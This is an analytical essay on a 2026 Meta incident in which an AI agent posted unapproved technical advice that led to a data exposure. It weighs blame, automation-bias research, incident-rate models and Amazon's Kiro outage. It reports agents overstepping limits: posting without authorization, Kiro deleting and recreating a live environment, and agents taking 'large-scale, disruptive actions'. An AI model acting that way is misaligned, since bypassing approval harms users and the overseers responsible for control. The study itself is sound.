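In March, the agent may likewise have disobeyed an instruction from the engineer or the tool's developers to wait for approval before posting. Or nobody may have told it to wait. It had a question from a forum and a way to reply there, and a model could easily treat posting a reply as the last step of the task. In that case, the agent would have misjudged what the engineer wanted without disobeying an instruction.

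Or the tool may have posted its answers by default. Companies sell workplace agents that can do this. Anthropic's instructions for using its model Claude in the chat program Slack describe a "Respond automatically" setting for channels and mention unprompted replies. If Meta's tool had a similar setting and someone had switched it on, the agent acted as configured. The mistake would then lie with the people who chose that setting, or who didn't make sure the engineer knew about it.

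We can't tell from the published reports which of these happened. Engadget wrote that the engineer "did not direct" the agent to post, and The Decoder that it posted "without any authorization". OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents* said that it posted without asking the engineer for permission. None of these reports mentions an instruction to wait, so although the agent may have disobeyed the engineer, nothing published supports that.

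The Verge reported that the reply was "only meant to be shown" to the person who requested it, which is weak evidence that the tool wasn't deliberately set to post publicly by default. But The Verge doesn't say whether the engineer intended the reply to be private or the tool was designed to keep it private, and the tool may have been set to post publicly by accident. Meta could probably settle the question by checking the engineer's request, the tool's standing instructions and settings, and the log showing how the reply reached the forum.

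Readers on Slashdot raised the same doubt within hours of the story appearing there. One asked whether the agent was "really rogue or working as designed", and another objected that the word implies intent. A third suspected that "Rogue AI did it" was a convenient excuse for people who hadn't understood their own tool. That is unfair to Meta, which offered no such excuse, but calling an agent rogue does direct attention to its behavior and away from the people who decided what it could do without asking.

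By August the press was using the term for much more serious behavior. Osmonbekov applied it to a Meta model that exploited a security vulnerability during a test, after an outside testing company had accidentally given the model internet access. The March forum reply has little in common with that. "Unapproved" describes it better and doesn't require guessing why the agent posted.

### The additional issues in Meta's report

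Engadget, relaying Meta's internal report, mentioned "unspecified additional issues." Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) attributes this point to an employee, who told The Information that other security issues had contributed to the incident's severity.

Both outlets were summarizing The Information, but they disagree about who said this and what the issues did. Unlike an issue that led to the breach, one that contributed to its severity might only have made it worse, for example by exposing more data or delaying the response. The Information may have reported both points, or one of the summaries may be imprecise.

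The "domino effect" in Engadget's account also suggests that further steps came between the acting engineer's change and the exposure. One Slashdot reader thought people were overlooking this part of the story. The reader argued that bots give wrong answers every day and people follow them, but found it strange that following one at Meta could open up data employees weren't supposed to see.

How much the agent's post mattered depends on what these issues were. If Meta's systems allowed one engineer to loosen an important access rule without a second person reviewing the change, bad advice from any source could have caused the exposure, and the agent would explain less of it than the headlines implied. But if one of the issues was that the agent's own approval step had failed, Clayton defended the tool without mentioning that fault.

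## Whether the warning label and the engineer's checks should have been enough

Clayton told The Verge that the footer disclaimer and the employee's reply showed the employee knew a bot had written the answer. Clayton also said the incident would not have happened if the acting engineer had "known better, or did other checks". The first claim does little to support the second, because a person can know that a bot wrote an answer without knowing that the answer is wrong.

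Suppose, for illustration, that the agent's technical advice was right 19 times out of 20. An engineer who knew this and saw the footer would have put the risk of an error at 5%. That is a good reason to check an answer before changing anything that protects user data. But if the same footer appears under every answer, it doesn't help anyone identify the wrong ones. That takes knowledge of the system, and if the engineer who acted on the advice had also posted the question, as Engadget reported, that was the knowledge they were looking for.

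### What the engineer could have known

Nobody has published the footer's wording. If it only identified the author as an AI tool, it was a much weaker warning than an instruction to test the advice before changing access rules. The engineer's reply and its timing are not public either. If the engineer addressed the bot as a bot before making the change, Clayton is right about what the engineer knew. If the reply came after the change, perhaps while people were working out what had gone wrong, it is poor evidence of what the engineer believed earlier.

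A disclaimer would also not have shown whether a person had read the answer before it was posted. An employee can ask an AI tool for an analysis, read it, and post it with the label still attached. In March the invoking engineer had not approved the post, but a colleague reading the thread may have had no way to tell. So the acting engineer could have been "fully aware" of dealing with a bot, as Clayton put it, and still have assumed that a competent colleague had looked at the advice first. It is unclear from the early reports whether the post appeared under the agent's name or the invoking engineer's.

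### Automation bias

People who follow bad advice despite knowing it came from a machine may be showing automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. They found that people overlooked problems an automated system had failed to flag, and that they acted on its incorrect advice. If automation bias played a part at Meta in March, it was the second of these errors.

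Knowing that a tool makes mistakes doesn't reliably stop people from accepting its answers. In focus groups for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described accepting AI answers that they knew might be wrong. When asked about verification, one student described consulting a second AI model, which "kept giving similar answers".

Discussions of automation bias often cite four conditions. The evidence is strongest that people defer more when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct mistaken suggestions labeled as coming from AI when a correction required extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people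 defer more as answers become harder to confirm independently.

A good record so far probably also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. But all the radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from the study how much of the drop came from the good record.

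Fluent writing is a popular explanation but has less evidence. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a paper on software engineers' use of language models, suggests that coherent output can lead people to accept it without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly. Findings on time pressure conflict, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

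The agent's answer was probably fluent, since language models usually write that way. We don't know whether the engineer who acted on it was in a hurry, how good the agent's earlier advice had been, or how hard this advice was to check.

People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, with automation bias rates of only 9.0% and 3.9%. So we can't assume that an engineer who sees an AI answer will simply obey it.

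### How often professionals miss wrong answers

One recent experiment comes fairly close to what an engineer does at work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. The programmers saw short functions, each paired with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers had to judge whether the rule was right. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases.

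The errors were often subtle. One function returned the elements that two lists had in common. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognized it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one caught the mistake. The incorrect assertion would have rejected a correct result whenever a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Across all the functions, programmers who spotted a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better.

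They also found that written explanations did not help overall, which is relevant to a forum post that offers advice in prose. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion did, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none.

These programmers had an easier job than the engineer at Meta in one respect, because their task was to look for errors, while the engineer presumably wanted to solve a problem quickly. But an engineer at work can run the code, look up the system's documentation or ask a colleague, whereas the participants were answering an online survey. The experiment also had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it shows that plausible errors are hard to find, but not that programmers trusted these ones because a machine had written them. Either way, the result counts against the idea that a competent engineer would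 simply have "known better".

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in another profession. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

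The trial is a useful comparison for the March incident because the physicians were trained professionals doing roughly their own kind of work with an optional tool. But the cases were fictitious, so a mistake couldn't harm a patient. The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't tell how the physicians would have done alone. It compared bad advice with good advice, and some of the gap may reflect how much the good advice helped the group that received it.

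### Whether labels help

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI tools that organizations provide, including those that employers give their staff. It separates skepticism (realizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, successfully or not) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Clayton's evidence concerns whether the employee knew who or what had written the answer, which comes before all three. In the review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions covered. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested them.

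The most favorable evidence for Meta comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the study, 400 online workers answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, which was often wrong by design, and could change their answer. Some also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". When wrong advice conflicted with their own answer to a logic question, people without the disclaimer switched to the advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw the disclaimer. This difference was borderline statistically significant, but a combined measure of how well people told good advice from bad improved more clearly. On the bean jars, the disclaimer made no significant difference on most measures.

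So a reminder to verify can work, at least on people who see it four times in ten minutes. Bo and colleagues doubted that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers, makes a similar point about standard text that appears under many different types of response. An engineer who used Meta's tools daily might have seen that footer hundreds of times. The participants in Bo's study had also committed to their own answer before seeing the advice, which made them think about the problem first, whereas someone asking a forum for help often has no answer yet.

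*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a more familiar warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Because the students relied so little on the advice even without a warning, there was little room for a warning to reduce that reliance. The estimate was also imprecise, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

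A label that only identifies the machine seems to do even less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on how much participants trusted the chatbot, how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. A blunter banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, lowered trust but didn't reliably make participants less convinced that they were right. Personal conflicts differ from access rules, where an engineer's feelings are less likely to be involved. But a banner can hardly change much by telling people something they already know, and Clayton argued that the employee already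 knew a machine was involved.

Several experiments have put AI labels on code:

- Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. All of the code was human-written, but some carried a label attributing it to a language model. Participants looked at the labeled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no more thorough a reading. The experiment did not measure whether they found more faults.
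- Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, asked 447 engineers at Microsoft to review four pieces of code in October and November 2025. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how they rated the code or the author, or to how many comments they left. A note that the author was junior lowered the ratings of both.
- *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI-written code, describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. A label attributing the revision to a human or an AI had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The paper also cites a study with a better result for labels, in which developers who knew that code came from a language model put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

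The Microsoft experiment probably resembles Meta's situation most closely. Nearly 98% of its participants used AI to generate code, and where almost everyone uses AI, a label is little help in judging whether a particular piece of work is good. The comparison is limited because the experiment's label described a human author who had used AI as a tool, while the agent at Meta wrote its answer alone. Butler and colleagues also couldn't tell how many participants had noticed the label.

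On this evidence, Meta's footer may have made the engineer pause, or it may have had no effect. A company that wants people to test an agent's advice before acting on it needs more than a footer.

### What "other checks" could have meant

Clayton did not specify the checks, and the word "other" could mean that the engineer had made some. The engineer could presumably have read the documentation, asked the colleague whose agent had answered, or tried the change on a copy of the system without real data.

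Ordinary testing can easily miss access rules that are too loose, though. If a rule is too strict, someone's work fails and they complain, but if it is too loose, everything runs. Suppose an engineer's program can't read a table of data, and the engineer is advised to widen the group of accounts allowed to read it. The engineer makes the change and the program works, so the advice seems sound. To find the problem, the engineer would have to check who else can read the table. We don't know whether the change in March was like this, but if it was, an engineer could have tested the advice conscientiously and still caused the exposure.

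A second reviewer is another engineer who reads and approves a proposed change before it takes effect. Anyone can ask a colleague for a second opinion, but only the employer can make the system refuse unreviewed changes. If two people each caught 49% of errors, as the programmers did in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 74%. The real figure would probably be lower, because an error that looks plausible to one engineer tends to look plausible to another. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) say AI-written code is harder to review because there is no author to ask what it was meant to do. According to the paper, skepticism toward such code makes reviews deeper and more effective, but also slower.

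In a small-scale trial, engineers apply the change to a few machines or accounts, watch what happens, and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. A careful engineer can sometimes arrange this alone, but for changes to shared systems the employer usually has to provide the means. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a problem, because engineers who monitor only crashes and speed would not notice that too many people could read a file.

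An automatic permissions test would address the March problem most directly. Before a change takes effect, software compares who can reach each sensitive dataset now with who could reach it afterwards. If more people could reach the data afterwards than a set limit allows, the software blocks the change or sends it to the person responsible for the data. The test works equally well whether a bot, a colleague or the engineer suggested the change, and it doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious. It would miss data that nobody had marked as sensitive, and it might miss an engineer copying records to a less protected place. The company also has to build the test before engineers can run it.

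It is unclear what safeguards Meta had in place. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, quotes his own 2022 finding that the company had looser processes and much less automated testing than other large technology firms. He also credits Facebook with one of the industry's most sophisticated systems for releasing changes automatically. The 2022 finding was almost four years old by the time of the incident, and neither observation is specifically about access to internal data. Meta's engineers had published a paper in 2024 on predicting which code changes would cause trouble, so the company knew that some changes deserve more scrutiny than others.

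Amazon responded to similar trouble by promising a check on the employer's side, whereas Clayton mentioned only the engineer's checks. According to Landymore, Amazon's leaders acknowledged at a March 2026 meeting that changes made with the help of generative AI were disrupting its main shopping business, and insisted that there would be more oversight of how such changes went live.

Some check would almost certainly have prevented the exposure. But that doesn't mean the engineer could have made that check, or that a reasonable engineer would have thought to look at who else had gained access.

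### The case for Meta's position

Still, Meta can fairly expect a lot from its engineers. It trains them and pays them well, partly for their judgment, and it gives some of them the power to change systems that protect other people's data. Someone with that power should treat any forum answer as a suggestion, whoever wrote it. This answer also had a footer identifying it as a bot's work, a label that many forums don't provide. If the engineer applied the advice without checking what it would do, that was a mistake, even if automation bias contributed to it.

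Some research also supports Meta's position. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and often wanted to finish quickly. In the four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks in their own field. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. A Meta engineer working on a Meta system has expertise and a reason to care. The newer results from physicians and programmers are less favorable to Meta, but they come from exercises in which a wrong answer harmed nobody.

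Stronger protections also have drawbacks. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, two stronger interventions, highlighting uncertain words and withholding the direct answer, reduced reliance on bad advice but in some settings also led people to ignore good advice. Requiring a second signature for every small change would take a company a lot of time and would probably teach reviewers to approve changes without reading them.

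I think this is a good reason to expect engineers to be careful, but a weak reason to rely on their care to prevent incidents. Suppose that Meta's engineers made 1,000 changes a week on the advice of agents, that 5% of the advice was bad, and that their checks caught 99% of the bad advice. Even with engineers this careful, a bad change would get through about once every two weeks. Each time, it would be true that the engineer responsible should have checked, but saying so would not make the next incident less likely.

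### Pressure to use AI at Meta

Reports from before the incident show that Meta was pushing its employees to use AI. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Janelle Gale, the company's head of people, told staff in a memo on 13 November 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would become part of their performance reviews from 2026. The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025) reported that using AI to deliver results and build productive tools would be a "core expectation". AI-driven impact would not count toward 2025 annual reviews, but Meta was already encouraging people to describe their AI achievements in their self-assessments. Both outlets relied on Business Insider, which had obtained the memo, so they are effectively one source.

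At an all-company meeting in January 2026, Meta's leaders outlined changes that tied ratings and rewards to evidence of AI-driven output, as HR Grapevine's *'Impact-evidence'* (2026) reported the following month. On 4 February, about five weeks before the incident, eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) described the policy of grading employees on AI use as "fully active".

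Other parts of the story came too late to explain what an engineer did in March. Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026) reported on 13 January that Meta was introducing a review system called Checkpoint, with larger rewards for top performers. But according to Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026), Checkpoint was not due to begin until the middle of the year. Orosz, who wrote in June about Meta pressing its engineers to use AI constantly, dated the collapse of the company's engineering culture to around April.

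The earlier evidence shows that employees had a reason to use AI, and to be seen using it, when the incident happened, but not that anyone had a reason to skip checks. Causing a SEV1 would not demonstrate the kind of impact Meta wanted. A system that rewards results may make engineers reluctant to spend an hour on careful checks, but nobody has reported that the acting engineer felt this way.

The incentive fits the invoking engineer better than the acting engineer. Gale's memo promised to reward people who used AI to improve their team's performance, and having an agent analyze a colleague's technical question is a small example of that. The acting engineer may not have chosen to use AI at all. If Engadget's account is right, they asked colleagues for help on a forum, and an AI agent answered.

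## Whether a human could have made the same error

Clayton's remaining argument, in The Verge's paraphrase, was that a human could have posted the same inaccurate advice.

There is a good case for this remark. Engineers gave each other bad advice on internal forums long before AI agents, and a company of Meta's size has to assume that some of what its staff read there is wrong. If one person following one bad answer could open up user data for two hours, the weakness was already in Meta's systems, and a colleague answering from memory could have caused the same exposure just as easily. Outsiders also hear about a skewed sample of incidents. The Information had an obvious reason to write about a "rogue AI agent" and would have had much less reason to write about an engineer who misremembered an access rule. People who judge from headlines will therefore tend to overestimate the share of incidents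 that comes from agents.

But readers can take the remark to mean any of three things:

1. A human could have given this advice.
2. A human would have been as likely to give it.
3. The agent therefore made no difference.

Clayton stated only the first. It is true, but it is a weak defense of Meta's use of agents unless at least one of the other two is also true.

### From "could" to "would"

The agent's answer was text that a person could have typed, and a competent engineer could probably have believed it too. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers failed to recognize about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. People who miss an error when reading can presumably make the same error when writing.

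Even if a human could have made the same error, that doesn't show how often humans or agents make it. Drinking makes drivers more likely to run red lights, even though sober drivers run them too. To compare Meta's agent with its engineers, we would need to know how many answers each had posted and how many of those were dangerous, but Meta hasn't published either number.

A single incident is too little data to show whether the agent makes such errors more often than people do. Suppose the agent had posted 1,000 answers by mid-March and only this one caused a serious incident. The obvious estimate is one incident per 1,000 answers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one in 40,000 to one in 180. The rate for human answers could easily lie in that range too. Critics who treat the incident as proof that agents give worse advice than people therefore have no better evidence than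 someone who takes Clayton's remark as proof that they don't.

The Verge answered Clayton in the same report, pointing out that a person might have tested the advice more and weighed it more carefully before posting it. This is a fair point, and it extends beyond testing. People who don't know the answer to a forum question usually don't post one, and people who half know it can write that they are guessing or ask what the change is for. Silence and hedging keep many bad answers from reaching someone who might follow them. In March the agent posted its reply without anyone deciding whether it was good enough to share.

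Still, The Verge's "might" is no stronger than Clayton's "could". Many people answer technical questions from memory. An agent can also test its advice if its developers give it the tools, though nobody has said whether this one did.

That depends largely on who would have answered instead of the agent. The engineer who maintains the system would probably not have made the error. The engineer who invoked the agent might have pasted its draft into the thread unchanged, and so posted the same error. Or nobody might have answered, and the employee who asked would have had to work something out alone.

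### Whether the agent made a difference

Even if humans and agents were equally likely to give bad advice, the March incident might not have happened if a human had answered the question. Suppose both give dangerous advice on one question in 100, and their errors are unrelated. If a colleague had answered instead of the agent, there would have been a 99% chance of safe advice and no exposure. Equal error rates mean only that Meta should expect the same number of incidents in the long run from the same number of answers, other things being equal.

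The 99% figure is too high if the natural answer to the question was the wrong one, because most colleagues might then have made the same mistake. Meta could test this fairly easily by giving the original question to 20 engineers who hadn't heard about the incident. If 15 of them recommended the same change, Clayton would have a much better argument than the one in The Verge. If none did, the agent's part in the exposure would be hard to dismiss, although that wouldn't settle who deserves the blame.

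### Counting answers as well as errors

The long-run harm from bad advice depends on more than how often the advice is wrong. A simple model has three factors:

Expected incidents = answers given × share dangerously wrong × share of those followed uncaught

"Followed uncaught" means someone acts on the answer and neither a person nor an automatic check stops the change in time. The numbers in the table are invented because no real ones are public.

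| | Human colleagues | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share dangerously wrong | 1% | 0.5% |
| Dangerously wrong answers | 10 | 25 |
| Share of those followed uncaught | 20% | 30% |
| Expected incidents | 2 | 7.5 |

The agent makes half as many errors per answer as its human colleagues and causes fewer incidents per 1,000 answers, 1.5 compared with 2. It still causes almost four times as many incidents in total, mainly because it answers five times as many questions. A spokesperson could truthfully call this agent safer than a person while the security team dealt with far more incidents than before.

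To get back to 2 incidents without posting less, the agent would have to be dangerously wrong in about 0.13% of its answers, 7.5 times less often than the humans. Readers could achieve the same result by being more cautious, but they would have to act on no more than 8% of its dangerous answers without catching the error, compared with 20% for their colleagues' answers. The 30% in the table is the most doubtful assumption. Automation bias could push the real figure up, but people sometimes distrust machines too much, and a bot label might bring it below the human figure. Even at 10%, the agent would cause 2.5 incidents.

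It matters much more whether the agent's answers replace human ones or add to them. If the agent answered the same 1,000 questions in place of human colleagues, it would cause 1.5 incidents instead of 2, making the company safer. If it answers 5,000, the comparison depends on what would have happened to the other 4,000 questions without it. Some engineers would guess if they got no answer. If guessing led to an incident on 0.2% of those questions, the company without the agent would have 10 incidents, 8 from guesses and 2 from human advice, compared with 7.5 with the agent. The totals would be equal if guessing led to an incident on about 0.14% of them. On these numbers, reducing guesswork is probably the best argument for the agent, but only someone with Meta's records could test it.

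The model also treats every answer as separate. An agent that misunderstands an access tool may give the same bad advice in every thread about it. That doesn't change the expected number of incidents, but it makes them more likely to cluster. Human colleagues tend to make more varied mistakes, and one may correct another.

The same factors matter in a dispute over content moderation at Meta. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its newer moderation AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans in the company's own tests. One of several unnamed employees who spoke to the Guardian countered that automated systems work faster than people, so mistakes can happen at a greater scale. Both may be right. If the 13% is a rate per decision, the total number of mistakes falls only if the number of decisions grows by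 less than about 15%. One employee also described "skeleton teams" of reviewers, some cut by half or two-thirds, and had tried to raise a problem with one moderation team but found that the whole team was gone. Even if the AI makes fewer mistakes, more of them will do damage when fewer people are left to catch them.

Agents may also make some mistakes that people rarely do. In November Reuters described a Meta employee whose Muse agent usually sent him weather and tide information for fishing. One day it added two bank balances, although he had never discussed banking with it, and he feared they were somebody else's. Reuters also reported that Muse had made up information about purchases, so the balances could have been fictitious. A human assistant might mix up two clients' messages, but adding bank balances to a fishing update would be a strange mistake for a person, and checks designed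 for human mistakes might not catch it.

An approval step would reduce the share of bad answers that people follow. If the engineers who invoked the agent had to read every draft and caught 49% of the dangerous ones, as the programmers in the assertion experiment did, the 7.5 incidents would fall to about 3.8. An automatic permissions test could reduce the number further. If it caught nearly every dangerous change, it would hardly matter who had written the advice, and Clayton's comparison would be a good defense. Whatever checks Meta had in March did not stop this change.

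### Amazon and the Kiro agent

Amazon had made much the same argument a month before Meta did. In mid-December 2025, its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. The interruption affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes that report in detail, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make some changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup on which the service ran. A change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval. But AWS treated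 Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it, with the same permissions, and this engineer did not need a second approval.

Employees also told the newspaper about a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee described the two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and wrote that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It also said that no customers had contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder quotes the company denying only that the second incident affected a "customer facing AWS service".

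Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that the company also stressed that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that users configure which actions it can take. After the interruption, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

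Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* conceded that an engineer might have made the same mistake, but objected that in this case no engineer had. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the agent made no difference to this interruption. But Gizmodo offered no evidence that Kiro was more likely than an engineer to make such a mistake.

Amazon's version of the argument is more specific than Meta's because Amazon identified the fault that a human could also have triggered. Anyone with those permissions could have deleted the environment. But the permissions explain only why Kiro could delete it. A human engineer would also have had to think that deleting it was a good idea. Some might have tried it, since rebuilding from scratch is an ordinary way to repair a test system, but most would probably have hesitated to rebuild a service that way while customers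 were using it.

Amazon's word "coincidence" is more defensible than it sounds. Gizmodo reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If AI is involved in most of the work, it will be involved in most of the incidents, even if it causes none of them. Amazon also said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. If that referred to mistakes per change, the tools could still have been adding to the total by producing more changes. By March, Landymore reported, Amazon's own leaders were acknowledging that AI-assisted changes had disrupted its shopping business.

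The Decoder suggested that the later safeguards did not fit well with Amazon's explanation of user error. That seems a little unfair, since peer review also catches human errors. If anyone with the same permissions could have caused the interruption, the sensible response is a check that applies to everyone, and Amazon introduced one. Meta made a similar argument but has not announced a comparable measure.

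Kiro also needed less human help to cause harm than Meta's agent, which could do so only if somebody followed its advice. Once the engineer had let Kiro proceed without a second approval, it made the change itself.

### Meta's internal figures

Evidence about the total number of incidents at Meta came out five months after the exposure. On 26 August 2026 Reuters published Katie Paul's investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). It concerned Project OT, a plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Paul had also obtained internal figures on code and incidents, which TechSpot and The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) both relayed. Compared with a year earlier:

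- Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220%.
- Changes that reached users as new or upgraded features rose 36%.
- Major technical and security incidents rose 40%.
- The time employees spent dealing with those incidents rose 70%.

According to *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026), the first two figures come from a post that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in early June. The Next Web reports that the incidents included service disruptions and possible data leaks. The March exposure seems to fit that description, though nobody has confirmed that Meta counted it.

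Reuters also found an internal Meta post from April, written within weeks of Clayton's statement, warning that AI agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". The warning doesn't contradict Clayton about March, because one wrong answer on a forum is not a large-scale action. But it is strong evidence against extending the human comparison to Meta's agents in general. People may be less likely to do this kind of damage partly because someone changing thousands of settings by hand has time to notice that the first few went wrong.

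Neither TechSpot nor The Next Web gives an example of what the agents did, so "disruptive" could mean anything from overloading a server to deleting data.

Meta declined to comment on the internal data, so it has neither disputed nor explained the figures. It did confirm that Project OT existed, and Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* quotes the company as saying it "didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise".

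Incidents rose to 1.40 times the previous year's total and code changes to 3.20 times, so incidents per code change fell by roughly 56% (1.40/3.20 ≈ 0.44). Changes that reached users rose only to 1.36 times the previous year's total, so incidents per user-facing change rose by about 3% (1.40/1.36 ≈ 1.03). A defender of Meta's agents could correctly cite the first result, and a critic the second. The time spent on each incident also rose, by about 21% (1.70/1.40).

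The first ratio follows the pattern in the invented example, with less risk per item, many more items and more incidents in total. But it is only reassuring if a code change represents about as much work as it did a year earlier. If agents split jobs into smaller pieces, or make many changes that achieve little, the number of changes goes up without any of the work becoming safer. User-facing changes are closer to what Meta wants from its engineers, and the number of incidents per user-facing change stayed about the same. However, that measure misses a lot of useful infrastructure work that never appears to users as a feature.

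Both ratios are also rough for other reasons. The 220% covers only internal platforms and infrastructure, while the incidents may have come from anywhere in the company. Bosworth's figures date from June, but the summaries don't say exactly which months the incident figures cover. Some incidents don't start with a code change. Hackers took over Instagram accounts, for example, by sending requests to Meta's support bot. The count would also rise if engineers became more willing to report problems, or if Meta broadened what it counts as a major incident. Without the underlying totals, we can't tell whether the 40% represents a handful of extra incidents or hundreds.

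The figures also don't isolate the effect of agents, because they don't separate agents' changes from people's. Gergely Orosz writes in *The Pulse* that Meta laid off about 10% of its engineers in May and moved another 20–30% to AI training work at around the same time. Some teams told him that they had lost engineers with critical knowledge of their systems. Their loss could cause more incidents and make each one take longer to fix, whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

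The May cuts can't explain everything, because Meta's infrastructure teams were already reporting "reliability warning signs" in March, and the warning about disruptive agents came in April. If the incident figures date from about the same time as Bosworth's post, the layoffs had been in effect for only a few weeks of the period the figures cover. But news reports of much deeper cuts were already unsettling employees in March, which may have affected their work.

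A better test would compare agents' changes with changes of similar size that people made to the same systems in the same months. Meta's incident reviews record root causes, so the company probably has most of the necessary data.

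## How responsibility can be divided

Better figures would show whether agents are making Meta's systems less safe, but not who was responsible for the exposure in March. Three meanings of "responsible" matter here. A person causes an outcome if it wouldn't have happened without something they did or failed to do. They deserve blame if they also ought to have acted differently, given what they knew or should have known. They are accountable if it is their job to explain what happened and put it right, whether or not they did anything wrong.

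Meta's incident process already separates accountability from blame. According to hamy.xyz, each incident, or SEV, has an owner who assigns the follow-up work. The owner is typically someone in charge of the system that caused the problem or was most affected by it. An engineer who joined the team running that system the day after an incident could own the SEV without being to blame for it.

At least six candidates could be responsible for the March exposure in one or more of these senses:

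- the acting engineer, who made the change
- the invoking engineer, who asked the agent for an analysis
- the team that built the agent and decided what it could do without asking
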